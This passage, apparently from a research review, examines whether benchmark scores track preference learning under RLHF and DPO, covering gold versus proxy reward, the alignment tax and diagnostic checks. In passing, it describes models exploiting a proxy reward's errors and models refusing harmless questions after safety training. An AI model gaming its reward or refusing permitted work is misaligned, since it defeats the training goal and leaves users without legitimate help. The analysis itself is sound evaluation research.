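A gold-reward experiment has a known target, and a capability benchmark doesn't. The gold reward also helps show where a failure came from. If the proxy reward hardly rises, the problem is probably in the training algorithm. If the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, the model has learned to exploit the proxy's errors. An MMLU score can't distinguish between these cases.

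Best-of-$n$ sampling changes which answer the user receives but leaves the model's parameters alone. Five of the six leaderboard tests use the model's probabilities for listed options, so their scores would be identical at every $n$. In the example above, the gold reward rises by a full standard deviation and then loses a third of that gain, while those five scores stay the same. Training, unlike best-of-$n$, does change the parameters, but the example still shows that answers can improve without any change in these scores.

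Experiments that report gold reward and capability benchmarks side by side are hard to find. The studies described here mostly plot rewards or win rates against KL divergence, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe as a stand-in for how much general ability the model has kept. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, reporting win rates from a reward model alongside several other evaluations, though people had labeled their training data. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, a length-penalized version of DPO had a win rate of 83.9% under the reward model, against 81.8% for ordinary DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-penalized version had 58.0% and ordinary DPO had 71.1%. The length-penalized version also did worse on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but these benchmarks use model judges too, so the study still doesn't compare gold reward with general capability benchmarks.

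A researcher who has saved models from before, at and after the peak in gold reward could fill this gap with little extra work by running MMLU and GSM8K on each of them. If benchmark scores measured preference learning, they should peak at the same point in training as gold reward and then fall. Some RLHF runs show reward rising while benchmark scores fall, but that reward is only a proxy, so its rise doesn't show whether the model was still learning the labeler's preferences.

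## Checking whether benchmark scores predict human preference

A benchmark score could be useful without measuring preference learning directly. Running a benchmark takes only computing time, and anyone can repeat it, while human votes are slow and expensive to collect. If people reliably preferred the models with higher scores, a researcher could run the benchmarks instead of collecting votes. This would require only that scores and preferences correlate, which is the weaker of the two claims in the first section.

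### The case for benchmarks

Studies that compare different models mostly support the claim that benchmark scores predict human preference. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) had people compare models' answers to 47 questions translated from MT-Bench. The models' results in these comparisons correlated at 0.86 with their scores on a set of Estonian exam questions. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction with seven audio models, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

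To predict human preference, a benchmark has to match what the users are doing. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the models' ranking in a human arena for Basque. Spanish benchmarks had no correlation with that ranking on average, and some had a strong negative correlation, because models that improved at Basque tended to get worse at other languages.

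*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. The researchers tested the four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. At least three paid annotators compared each model's answer with GPT-3.5's on a seven-point scale. The 2,104 annotators rated answers to 11,291 single questions and responses in 2,081 longer conversations. The researchers sorted the ratings into 55 categories and correlated each category with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

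Most of the correlations were strongly positive. HellaSwag, ARC and several parts of MMLU were among the best predictors. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can be "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences".

The exceptions were ratings for safety and for prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, which correlated *negatively* with most benchmarks, and ratings for help with language and open question answering, which didn't correlate with most of them. The safety result may mean that more capable models are easier to lead into bad behavior, or that the safety tests were poor. Either way, developers often use preference optimization to make models safer, and on this evidence higher scores on most benchmarks would have predicted lower safety ratings.

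### Four models of different sizes

Each of these correlations is based on four data points, one per model. With only four models, two unrelated, normally distributed scores are equally likely to have any correlation between −1 and 1, so the correlation will exceed 0.8 by chance a tenth of the time. The study's 8,800 correlations all use the same four models, so they aren't independent evidence.

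The small sample also undermines two other results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions were enough to describe all the correlations, but this is guaranteed with four models, because four numbers have only three independent differences. They also closely predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using an equation fitted to the other three models. But if benchmark scores and human ratings both improve steadily with model size, three models are usually enough to predict the fourth. They warn against reading too much into these predictions.

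The main problem is that the four models differ mostly in size, which is partly why Schaeffer and colleagues chose Llama 2. A bigger sample of the same kind would not fix this. Size is the shared cause described in the first section, so the number of parameters would probably have predicted the ratings about as well as MMLU did, even though it does not measure preference learning. All four models had also gone through RLHF. If that training had taught them nothing, the larger models would probably still have scored higher on both MMLU and the human ratings.

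Benchmark scores can correlate strongly with human preference across model sizes but not among versions of one model. In this invented example, a laboratory trains three versions of each size, with light, medium and heavy preference optimization. Each cell gives the benchmark score, then the win rate against a fixed competitor.

| Size | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47 / 28 | 46 / 34 | 45 / 28 |
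| 13B | 55 / 36 | 54 / 42 | 53 / 36 |
| 34B | 63 / 44 | 62 / 50 | 61 / 44 |
| 70B | 71 / 52 | 70 / 58 | 69 / 52 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.95 across all 12 models but exactly zero within any row. Each increase in training slightly lowers benchmark accuracy, while the win rate rises and then falls, as it did in the overoptimization experiments. The benchmark is therefore a safe guide for choosing between a 7B and a 70B model, but not for choosing among the three 7B versions, where the lightly trained one scores highest even though people prefer the medium one.

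The overall correlation is high because model size accounts for 99% of the variation in benchmark scores and 91% in win rates. The differences due to training are too small to affect the correlation much, but they are the only ones that matter when a paper compares training methods on one starting model.

In real data, too, benchmark scores predict helpfulness less well when the models are more alike. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used results for more than 4,000 models from the newer Open LLM Leaderboard. They had no human votes for so many models, so they used a reward model to rate the helpfulness of each model's answers. The rank correlation between average benchmark score and helpfulness was 0.61 in a random sample of about 90 models of all sizes. Among the 142 models with at least 70 billion parameters, it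 was 0.15, which is within the margin of error of zero. The model with the higher benchmark average was also rated more helpful in 72% of pairs from the mixed sample, compared with 54% of pairs of large models.

The decline wasn't perfectly steady, as the correlation rose from 0.25 for models above 13 billion parameters to 0.33 for those above 30 billion. A second helpfulness reward model gave lower correlations throughout, from 0.38 in the mixed sample to 0.04 among the largest models. Even the large models vary far more than copies of one SFT model.

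Using the same answers, Gutierrez and colleagues then gave each of some 21,000 benchmark questions its own weight, fitted so that the total reproduced the helpfulness ranking of the smaller models. For the models above 70 billion parameters, which weren't used in the fitting, the correlation between benchmark score and helpfulness rose from 0.15 with the plain average to 0.71 with the weighted total. The answers to benchmark questions therefore contain information about which models a reward model will score highly, but the plain average loses most of it.

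But the reweighted total is no longer a capability score. Weights can be negative, so a correct answer can lower the total. A question can also help predict a ranking even if it is unrelated to what the ranking measures. When the researchers used the method in a separate test to predict how models would rank on a physics exam, one of the most heavily weighted questions was a request for a rap that avoids the words "Yo", "check" and "peace". The method also needs an existing preference ranking of many models. It took around 1,000 models to work well when they were added in order of size, though a well-chosen group of 20 could be enough.

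### Nine reward models and one language model

To test whether benchmarks can measure the effect of preference optimization, researchers have to keep the starting model fixed and change only the preference training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using human voters to find out which tests of a reward model predict how much people will like a language model trained with it.

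The experiment started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 8,000 prompts, most from Chatbot Arena, with 500 each from the training material of a mathematics benchmark and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt. Nine reward models then each scored all the answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt was paired with one of the others and labeled as preferred. DPO on the nine datasets produced nine language models that differed only in which reward model had labeled their data.

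Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing these models with each other and with three unmodified Llama models. Frick and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to calculate Arena scores. A lead of 38 points on the Arena's scale corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons.

They also tested the reward models in two ways. Accuracy on human preferences is the share of 16,038 older Arena votes, leaving out ties, in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the voter chose. Accuracy on correctness is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the right answer higher than the wrong one, where the same language model wrote both answers to the same question. The questions came from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics (MATH), science, programming and instruction following.

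| Reward model | Human preferences (%) | MATH (%) | Correctness, average (%) | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6 | 79 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6 | 71 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1 | 73 | 60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1 | 68 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6 | 71 | 61 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4 | 70 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6 | 63 | 56 | 1173 |
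| InternLM2 20B | 61.0 | 70 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3 | 65 | 61 | 1172 |

The starting model scored 1178, and four of the nine runs ended slightly below that. The margins of error are about ten points either way, so these four could be ties.

Accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena scores better than average correctness did, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.60 in the table. Correctness on mathematics alone did at least as well, at 0.75. Frick and colleagues explain the weaker result for average correctness by noting that the correct answer is not always the preferred one. For example, the 20B version of InternLM2 recognized correct answers better on average than the 7B version, but the model trained with the 20B version scored 31 points lower on human preference.

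With nine data points, though, the difference between 0.71 and 0.60 means very little. The true correlations could plausibly lie between 0.1 and 0.9 for human preferences and between −0.1 and 0.9 for correctness. The results also depend heavily on Athene 70B, which ranks first in every column. Without it, the correlations drop to 0.55 for human preferences, 0.33 for average correctness and 0.61 for mathematics. Their order stays the same, but the correlation for average correctness falls by almost half.

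An advantage of the correctness tests is that style affects them less. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for answer length and formatting, the correlations with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness didn't change. A baseline that always picks the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, beating three of the nine reward models, but scored 46% on the correctness tests, which is worse than guessing. High accuracy on human votes can therefore come partly from favoring long answers, so a researcher who wants to know whether training improved the substance of answers has good reason to use both tests.

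The experiment also suggests that choosing reward models by their benchmark rank can be risky. Frick and colleagues picked their nine reward models largely from the top of RewardBench, then the standard test of such models. Within this select group, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower human preference for the models trained with those reward models.

### From the reward model to the trained model

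The 75% correlation for mathematics concerns the reward model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, not the trained language model's own score on MATH. Citing this study as evidence that MATH scores predict the success of preference optimization requires assuming that a reward model that recognizes correct mathematics produces a language model that does more of it. That could happen, since some of the training prompts were mathematics problems, but we can't tell from the votes whether it did. People might have liked the new models for different reasons.

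The Arena scores give some reason to doubt that the relationship between benchmarks and preferences across model sizes also holds for training. The unmodified 70B version of Llama 3.1 scored 1228, 50 points above the 8B version. DPO on 8,000 pairs labeled by Athene 70B raised the 8B version's score by 38 points. If the relationship held, this training should also have closed about three quarters of the gap between the two versions in knowledge and mathematics, which seems very unlikely.

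Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduce a harder successor to RewardBench in *RewardBench 2*. They put 17 reward models through the two kinds of test that Frick and colleagues designed, and found a correlation of 0.93 between accuracy on correctness and accuracy on human preferences. Accuracy on human preferences also had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a reward model can find the one good answer among four.

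This correlation is high partly because the 17 reward models included three that the team had deliberately made poor by training them on flipped labels. Such models can be expected to fail both tests, and the worst agreed with human voters 36% of the time and preferred the correct answer 40% of the time. Without these three, the correlation drops to 0.63, so the tests are related but not interchangeable. The Llama 2 models posed the same problem, though they differed in size rather than in the quality of their training data. In both cases, including a wide range of models made two abilities look almost identical.

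Unlike Frick and colleagues, Malik and colleagues also tested the trained language models on benchmarks. They used PPO to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with each reward model, then averaged each resulting model's scores over nine benchmarks. Before this training, Tülu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1.

The reward models' own scores predicted this average poorly. The reward model with the highest accuracy on correctness, 64.6%, produced a language model that averaged 54.5, hardly better than the starting point. Another, with an accuracy of only 57.5%, produced a language model that averaged 60.2. Malik and colleagues attribute the first result to a mismatch between the reward model, which was trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Tülu, a different descendant of the same base model. Reward models trained only on prompts unlike those used in PPO also gave weaker results.

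Nine of the reward models had neither of these problems and hadn't learned from flipped labels. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, accuracy on correctness correlated negatively with the final average (−0.44), though such small differences between the averages are probably mostly noise. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may have made the results more similar.

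The benchmarks could hardly distinguish the nine working setups from one another, but they did reveal large failures. Training with the worst of the flipped reward models lowered the average from 54.1 to 38.0.

Malik and colleagues report benchmark averages for their language models, but nobody voted on those models, so the averages can't be compared with human preference. Frick and colleagues have human votes, but for different models trained with different algorithms. Combining the two results would require assuming that benchmark scores predict human preference, which is the claim being checked.

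### Experiments that change only the training

A few newer experiments measure both benchmark scores and preference on the same trained models, with judge models in place of people. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares DPO with a new method, MMPO, at several values of β. Judge models compared each trained model's answers with the SFT model's answers on AlpacaEval prompts. DPO with β = 0.01 had the highest win rate of all the settings, but its average on a suite of standard benchmarks was 1.5% lower than MMPO's.

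The paper presents this as a point in favor of MMPO, which is fair if the goal is a good balance between the two scores. But it counts against using one score to predict the other, because a researcher with only the benchmark results would have passed over the training run whose answers the judges liked best. The gap is small, and the win rates depend on the judges' preferences, so this is one counterexample rather than a measured correlation.

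The 2026 papers by Pang and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues also report both kinds of score, again using judge models. The DPO experiments by Feuer and colleagues gave results similar to the MMPO paper's, with the judge's scores rising for all three models while world knowledge fell. None of this work estimates how strongly benchmark scores and human votes correlate among models that differ only in their preference training.

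The most direct test would be to run MMLU and GSM8K on the nine models that Frick and colleagues trained and compare the results with the Arena scores. With only nine models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.67 to stand out clearly from chance. With 30 models, 0.36 would be enough, but at the same number of votes per model, that would take about 30,000 votes.

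## Reading a fall in benchmark scores

Researchers have usually treated a fall in benchmark scores after preference training as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues gave that name to the losses of a model whose answers labelers clearly preferred. If the scores measured preference learning, those losses would mean that the training had failed.

### The tax during training

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how the tax changed during training. They first fine-tuned a small open model, OpenLLaMA 3B, on conversations. Then, in each round of training, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the model learned to imitate those answers. As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions, which included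 ARC, rose at first and then fell.

Someone judging this run by the common-sense scores would have called it a success early on and a failure later, although the proxy reward was rising at both points.

Lin and colleagues then tried to prevent the losses. They stopped training early, penalized changes to the parameters, trained only a small set of added parameters, and trained the model to imitate its earlier self. Each of these methods preserved some ability but lowered the reward. A KL penalty helped only partly. Replaying the original training text worked well for reading comprehension but less well for translation and common sense, perhaps because the replayed text, even at 400 million tokens, was only about 0.03% of the original.

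Model averaging was both the simplest method and the best compromise. It takes a weighted average of each parameter's values before and after RLHF, with no further training. Lin and colleagues report that at one setting it reduced the tax without lowering the reward. They also tried a refined version, with separate weights for different groups of layers, on Zephyr 7B, a Mistral model trained with DPO. The model's reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, which is within the range of chance but is no sign of a loss.

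The averaging results suggest that at least part of the loss in abilities was avoidable. If every remedy had lowered reward, one could argue that the model had to lose those abilities to learn the preferences.

### Which scores fall

The SimPO study by Meng and colleagues shows how much the alignment tax varies from test to test. They applied nine training methods to two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, their own SFT version and the developer's finished chat version, for a total of 36 runs. The table compares each run with its starting model and leaves out two ties.

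| Test | Runs that rose | Runs that fell | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11 | 25 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| ARC | 28 | 7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| HellaSwag | 28 | 8 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 33 | 3 | 16.3 | 1.5 |
| WinoGrande | 25 | 10 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| GSM8K | 7 | 29 | 14.0 | 24.8 |

MMLU scores stayed within one point of the starting score in 32 of the 36 runs. GSM8K scores fell in most runs, sometimes by a lot, but some of the falls are too small to mean much. For example, all nine methods lowered the finished Mistral chat model's GSM8K score, five of them by less than two points, or fewer than 27 questions.

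The largest fall came from R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalizes length. It lowered the Llama 3 chat model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 68.7 to 43.9. But the same run raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which a judge scores, from 26.0% to 41.1%.

A supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answers, does not always preserve a model's mathematics score. Meng and colleagues single out ORPO as the method that kept its score, and they credit its SFT term. But ORPO's score rose only in the two settings that began with their own SFT models, and fell by about four points in each of the other two. CPO and SLiC-HF, which also have such a term, followed the same pattern. RRHF has one too, yet it lowered the Mistral SFT model's score from 28.1 to 4.8.

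### The same methods without the fall

Two years later, Qu and colleagues repeated much of this experiment for their paper on LSC-DPO, using the same base model (Llama 3 8B), fine-tuning data and preference data. Their new method raised the GSM8K score from 49.2 to 54.0. Several older methods that had lowered the score in the earlier experiment also raised it this time. The table gives the change in GSM8K score from the SFT model, in points, for the eight methods tested in both studies.

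| Method | Meng and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −7.7 | +5.8 |
| IPO | −23.7 | +5.2 |
| KTO | −7.4 | +4.2 |
| SimPO | −14.8 | +3.3 |
| R-DPO | −7.1 | −9.6 |
| CPO | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| SLiC-HF | +2.5 | −2.7 |
| ORPO | +3.7 | −4.9 |

Seven of the eight methods changed direction. On a second model, Qwen3 8B, ORPO even lowered the score from 82.2 to 67.5.

The clearest case is DPO, whose length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% in the first study and 19.2% in the second. By that measure, the two models had learned the preferences about equally well, but one had lost almost eight points in mathematics and the other had gained almost six.

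The cause of the reversal is unclear. Qu and colleagues also ran the SimPO study's released models through their own tests and got "highly similar results", but they don't say what the results were similar to. If the old models scored like the new ones, the scoring must have produced the original falls, and the models never lost the ability. If the old models got their published scores again, something in the training must have differed. Meng and colleagues had suggested several possible reasons for the falls, including the training data, the training settings and a mismatch in how the test presented its questions to a chat model.

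### How the preference pairs affect the tax

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for causes of the alignment tax in the preference data. They sorted pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers by one feature at a time, divided them into five equal groups, and used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each group. They measured the tax by averaging scores on five tests: MMLU, ARC, GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They measured preference learning by ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

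Kim and colleagues tested three features that they expected to increase risk. The first is a large reference margin in either direction. This margin is how much more probable, per token, the preferred answer is than the rejected one under the reference model. The second is a large difference in length between the two answers, and the third is a vocabulary close to that of the benchmarks. Each cell below gives the result, in points, for the group with the lowest expected risk, then for the group with the highest.

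| Feature | Fall in benchmark average | Gain in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 / 3.48 | 3.33 / 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 / 2.19 | 3.20 / 3.12 |
| Similarity to benchmark text | 0.95 / 0.85 | 3.80 / 1.67 |

The bottom two rows matter most because they show that benchmark loss and preference learning evidently respond to different things. Pairs with very unequal lengths caused almost six times the benchmark loss of pairs with similar lengths, but the models learned the preferences equally well from both. Pairs that resembled benchmark text produced less than half the preference learning of the least similar pairs, with the same benchmark loss. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

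The effect of length follows from the DPO loss. For one pair, the loss depends on the margin $m=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)$, where $\rho$ is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average of this change per token, on the log scale, for the preferred and rejected answers. Let $\bar r$ be the mean of those two numbers and $\bar\ell$ the mean length of the answers. Then

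$$m=\bar r\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell .$$

Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training makes every token in both about 1% more likely. The second term is zero because the change per token is the same in both answers. But the first term is $0.01\times200=2$, so the loss falls as though the model had learned something about quality. If the answers were the same length, the same change would not affect the loss. Kim and colleagues argue that the model learns little from such pairs, even though they change its parameters a lot.

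They combined the three features into one risk score and trained on the safest 5% of pairs. With the harmlessness data, Llama lost 0.9 points on the benchmarks and gained 10.8 in ranking accuracy. When it trained on all the pairs, it lost 5.4 and gained 8.7. Training on a random 5% lost only 1.1 benchmark points, so most of the reduction in loss came from using less data. The selection did help the model learn more, since the random subset raised ranking accuracy by only 7.0 points.

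Kim and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high as Qu and colleagues did, and made three passes through the data instead of one. These differences may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found a fall in benchmark scores and Qu and colleagues mostly didn't.

### Finding the cause of a fall

When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on all the helpfulness pairs, IFEval fell by 9.9 points, GSM8K by 8.6 and HumanEval by 3.7, but MMLU fell by only 2.6 and ARC by 2.1. The first three benchmarks require the model to write its answer, whereas the scoring code for MMLU and ARC only compares probabilities. So training may have changed how the model writes more than what it knows. But a written solution also gives a model more chances to make a real mistake, so this pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. A researcher who wants to know why a score fell has to test the possible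 causes separately, and most of these tests take little effort.

A benchmark score may fall because training damaged the ability it tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's loss on a general task such as coding, a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ changes that loss by about $\langle g_i,\Delta\theta\rangle$. A training step meant to make the model safer can therefore make it worse at coding if the safety and coding gradients are not orthogonal. The paper's method removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the coding gradient. For example, if the safety gradient is $(3,4)$ and the coding gradient points along the first axis, the method steps along $(0,4)$, which leaves the coding loss unchanged to a first approximation.

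With this correction, the average gain over Sun and colleagues' safety and general tests rose from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after SFT and DPO. Because the average combines safety and ability, it doesn't show how much of the tax came from overlapping gradients. Sun and colleagues call the overlap only one source of the tax and name others, including badly calibrated refusals and sensitivity to the choice of benchmark.

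Evaluators can check for forgetting by testing the same knowledge in several formats, such as multiple choice and written answers. They can also give the model 20 attempts at each problem. If it solves as many problems within those attempts as the original model did, the ability is probably still there, though less reliable on the first try.

**Format and chat template.** A model that used to end with a bare number may now end with a friendly sentence, and the scoring code may then pick out the wrong number or none. Chat models also rely on special markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins, so a test that omits them can put a chat model at a disadvantage. One easy check is to run the test with and without these markers. Another is to vary the number of solved examples in the prompt, which show the model the expected format. If the gap between the old and new models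 shrinks as examples are added, the fall was probably at least partly due to format.

Running a second answer parser, or having a person read a sample of the failures, gives a more direct estimate. Suppose a score falls from 69% to 50%, and a reader finds a correct solution in 30% of the new model's answers that the code marked wrong. The corrected score is $50+0.3\times50=65\%$. The old model's failures need to be checked the same way. If 5% of those were also correct, its score becomes 70.6%, and the real fall is between five and six points instead of 19.

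A score can fall because preference optimization made the model's answers longer or more hedged. Many tests cut an answer off after a fixed number of tokens, so a model that has learned to give long explanations may never reach the result. Counting the answers that hit the limit, then rerunning the test with a higher limit, will show whether this happened. A model may also have learned to give two answers under different assumptions when the test accepts only one.

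Scores sometimes fall because the model learned what the labelers rewarded. The labeler in the first section preferred the answer about walking around the world that assumed eight hours of walking a day. But a school problem that gives a distance and a speed is solved by plain division. A model that has learned to add realistic assumptions could therefore get it wrong. Asking both the original and the optimized model to use only the information given in the problem would test for this.

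After safety training, a model may refuse to answer harmless questions about viruses or computer security. This can happen in any test with written answers, but not in the five leaderboard tests that compare probabilities. One can check for this by counting the refusals and comparing the two models on the questions both answered.

DPO and SimPO can widen the gap between the two answers in a preference pair while making both less likely. This is especially harmful in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ by one token. Making "2 + 2 = 5" less likely can also make "2 + 2 = 4" less likely. One can check for this by measuring how training changed the probability of preferred answers in held-out pairs, and of correct written solutions to problems like those in the benchmark.

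Meng and colleagues tried a remedy in a later version of their Llama 3 chat experiment, which used a better reward model to label the pairs. SimPO lowered the GSM8K score from 68.7 to 55.7. When they added a supervised fine-tuning term like ORPO's, the score was 64.1, which recovered about two thirds of the loss. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the extra term could also have preserved the answer format.

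A fall can have several causes at once, so a check that explains ten points of it may leave five unexplained. Running every check on the starting model is also useful, as in the example with the second parser, because a more lenient test usually raises both models' scores.

### Falls with and without learning

Kim and colleagues report benchmark scores and ranking accuracy for the same models, so their results show whether a fall in benchmark scores is informative about preference learning. They trained two models on helpfulness and on harmlessness, using all the preference pairs, a random 5%, or 5% chosen by one of ten selection methods. Four of these runs show the range of results, with changes given in points.

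| Model and data | Benchmark average | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmlessness, all pairs | −5.4 | +8.7 |
| Llama, helpfulness, chosen by Selective DPO | −5.2 | +5.6 |
| Llama, helpfulness, chosen by LESS | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, helpfulness, chosen by OGS | −0.8 | −0.3 |

The two runs on Llama's helpfulness data each lost about five points on the benchmarks, but one learned more than twice as much as the other. The Qwen run learned nothing by this measure, and its benchmark scores fell slightly.

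Across the 12 runs for each model and dataset, larger falls in benchmark scores went with slightly more preference learning. The four correlations lie between 0.27 and 0.46. With 12 runs each, none is clearly different from zero, but they don't support the idea that a fall means the model failed to learn. A weak positive correlation would make sense, because longer or more forceful training can increase both preference learning and the fall in scores.

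Ranking accuracy doesn't show whether a model writes better answers, but the win rates from Qu and colleagues support the same conclusion. On Llama 3 8B, R-DPO lowered GSM8K by 9.6 points and raised the length-corrected win rate from 6.8% to 19.5%. ORPO lowered GSM8K by only 4.9 points, but its win rate was 6.4%, no better than before training. Someone comparing only the GSM8K scores would have wrongly concluded that R-DPO was the less successful method.

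A fall in benchmark scores measures a side effect of preference optimization. The side effect may be serious, and anyone claiming to have made a better model overall has to account for it. But scores can fall whether the model learned the preferences well, badly or not at all.

A lower benchmark score suggests that preference optimization failed only if the benchmark tests what the labelers rewarded. For example, if labelers consistently preferred correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and the model's GSM8K score falls, the model probably failed to learn what the preference pairs were meant to teach, provided the researcher has ruled out format, length and refusals as causes.

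## Spotting weaker preference learning that scores higher

When preference optimization weakens some of a model's abilities, a model that learned less from the preference pairs has often lost less ability too. It can then score higher on benchmarks than a trained model that learned the preferences better. The reference model is the extreme case, since it hasn't been trained on the pairs and keeps all its original ability.

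### Why an untouched model can score highest

In the ideal solution from the first section, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ that multiplies each answer's probability approaches 1 as β grows, whether the answer is good or bad. At a very high β, the ideal model is nearly identical to the reference model, so it keeps the reference model's benchmark scores.

Suppose every prompt has two answers and the reference model writes each half the time. The preferred answer has a reward one point higher, so 73% of labelers choose it. The preferred answer is correct on 60% of prompts and the rejected answer on 70%, perhaps because labelers like a confident tone. An ideally trained model writes the preferred answer with probability $\sigma(1/\beta)$. The table compares three checkpoints trained at different values of β, with all results in percent.

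| Checkpoint | Writes the preferred answer | Accuracy | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| β = 10 | 52.5 | 64.8 | 50.6 |
| β = 1 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 55.3 |
| β = 0.1 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 61.6 |

Someone choosing among the three trained checkpoints by accuracy would pick the one with β = 10, which has learned almost nothing. The problem is visible in the top row, where the reference model is more accurate than all three.

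The covariance formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains when this happens. It works for any score of an answer, so let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When β is large, perfect training changes the average reward and the accuracy by about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)}{\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(c,r)}{\beta}.$$

In the example, the covariance is −0.025, so at a β of 10 accuracy falls by a quarter of a percentage point. Whenever the covariance is negative, ranking high-β models by accuracy reverses their ranking by reward. When it is positive, the two rankings agree, and a higher score does go with more learning. However, the formula assumes that accuracy and reward are measured on the same prompts. Benchmarks use other questions, and training changes the model's answers to them through shared parameters in ways the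 formula can't predict.

### Distance moved and ability lost

Experiments support the idea that models forget more as training moves them further from where they started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, with different settings, on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They then tested the models on the new task and on six older benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in how much the language models forgot. It explained 96% in a small image-classification experiment, which took little enough compute to run to completion. The size of the change in the parameters explained much less there, 34% to 58% depending on how they measured it.

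To reach the same accuracy, reinforcement learning changed the model less than supervised fine-tuning did, and it preserved more of the model's old abilities. SimPO, using pairs of correct and incorrect science answers, behaved much like supervised fine-tuning.

These tasks had correct answers and didn't involve human preferences, so the results concern forgetting more than preference learning. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't know why larger shifts cause forgetting, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. Still, a benchmark score can hold up for at least two reasons. The method may have taught the model a lot while shifting it only a little, or it may have hardly changed the model.

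### One experiment with both measures

The clearest data on such reversals come from Saeed Najafi and Alona Fyshe's MMPO paper, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*. MMPO raises the combined probability of the two answers in a pair and adds a DPO-like term that favors the preferred one. Najafi and Fyshe compared it with DPO and SimPO on four instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained on about 73,000 preference pairs, mostly from UltraFeedback, for five epochs at each of three β values (0.01, 0.05 and 0.5).

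To measure preference learning, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared each trained model's answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with those of its own starting model. The win rates are corrected for answer length and averaged across the two judges. A win rate of 50% means that the judges preferred the trained model's answers no more than the starting model's. The benchmark score is the average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC.

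For each model and method, the table shows the checkpoint with the best benchmark average and the one with the best win rate. Each cell gives the benchmark average, then the win rate.

| Model | Method | Best benchmark average | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | DPO | 33.1 / 6.2 | 32.8 / 16.3 |
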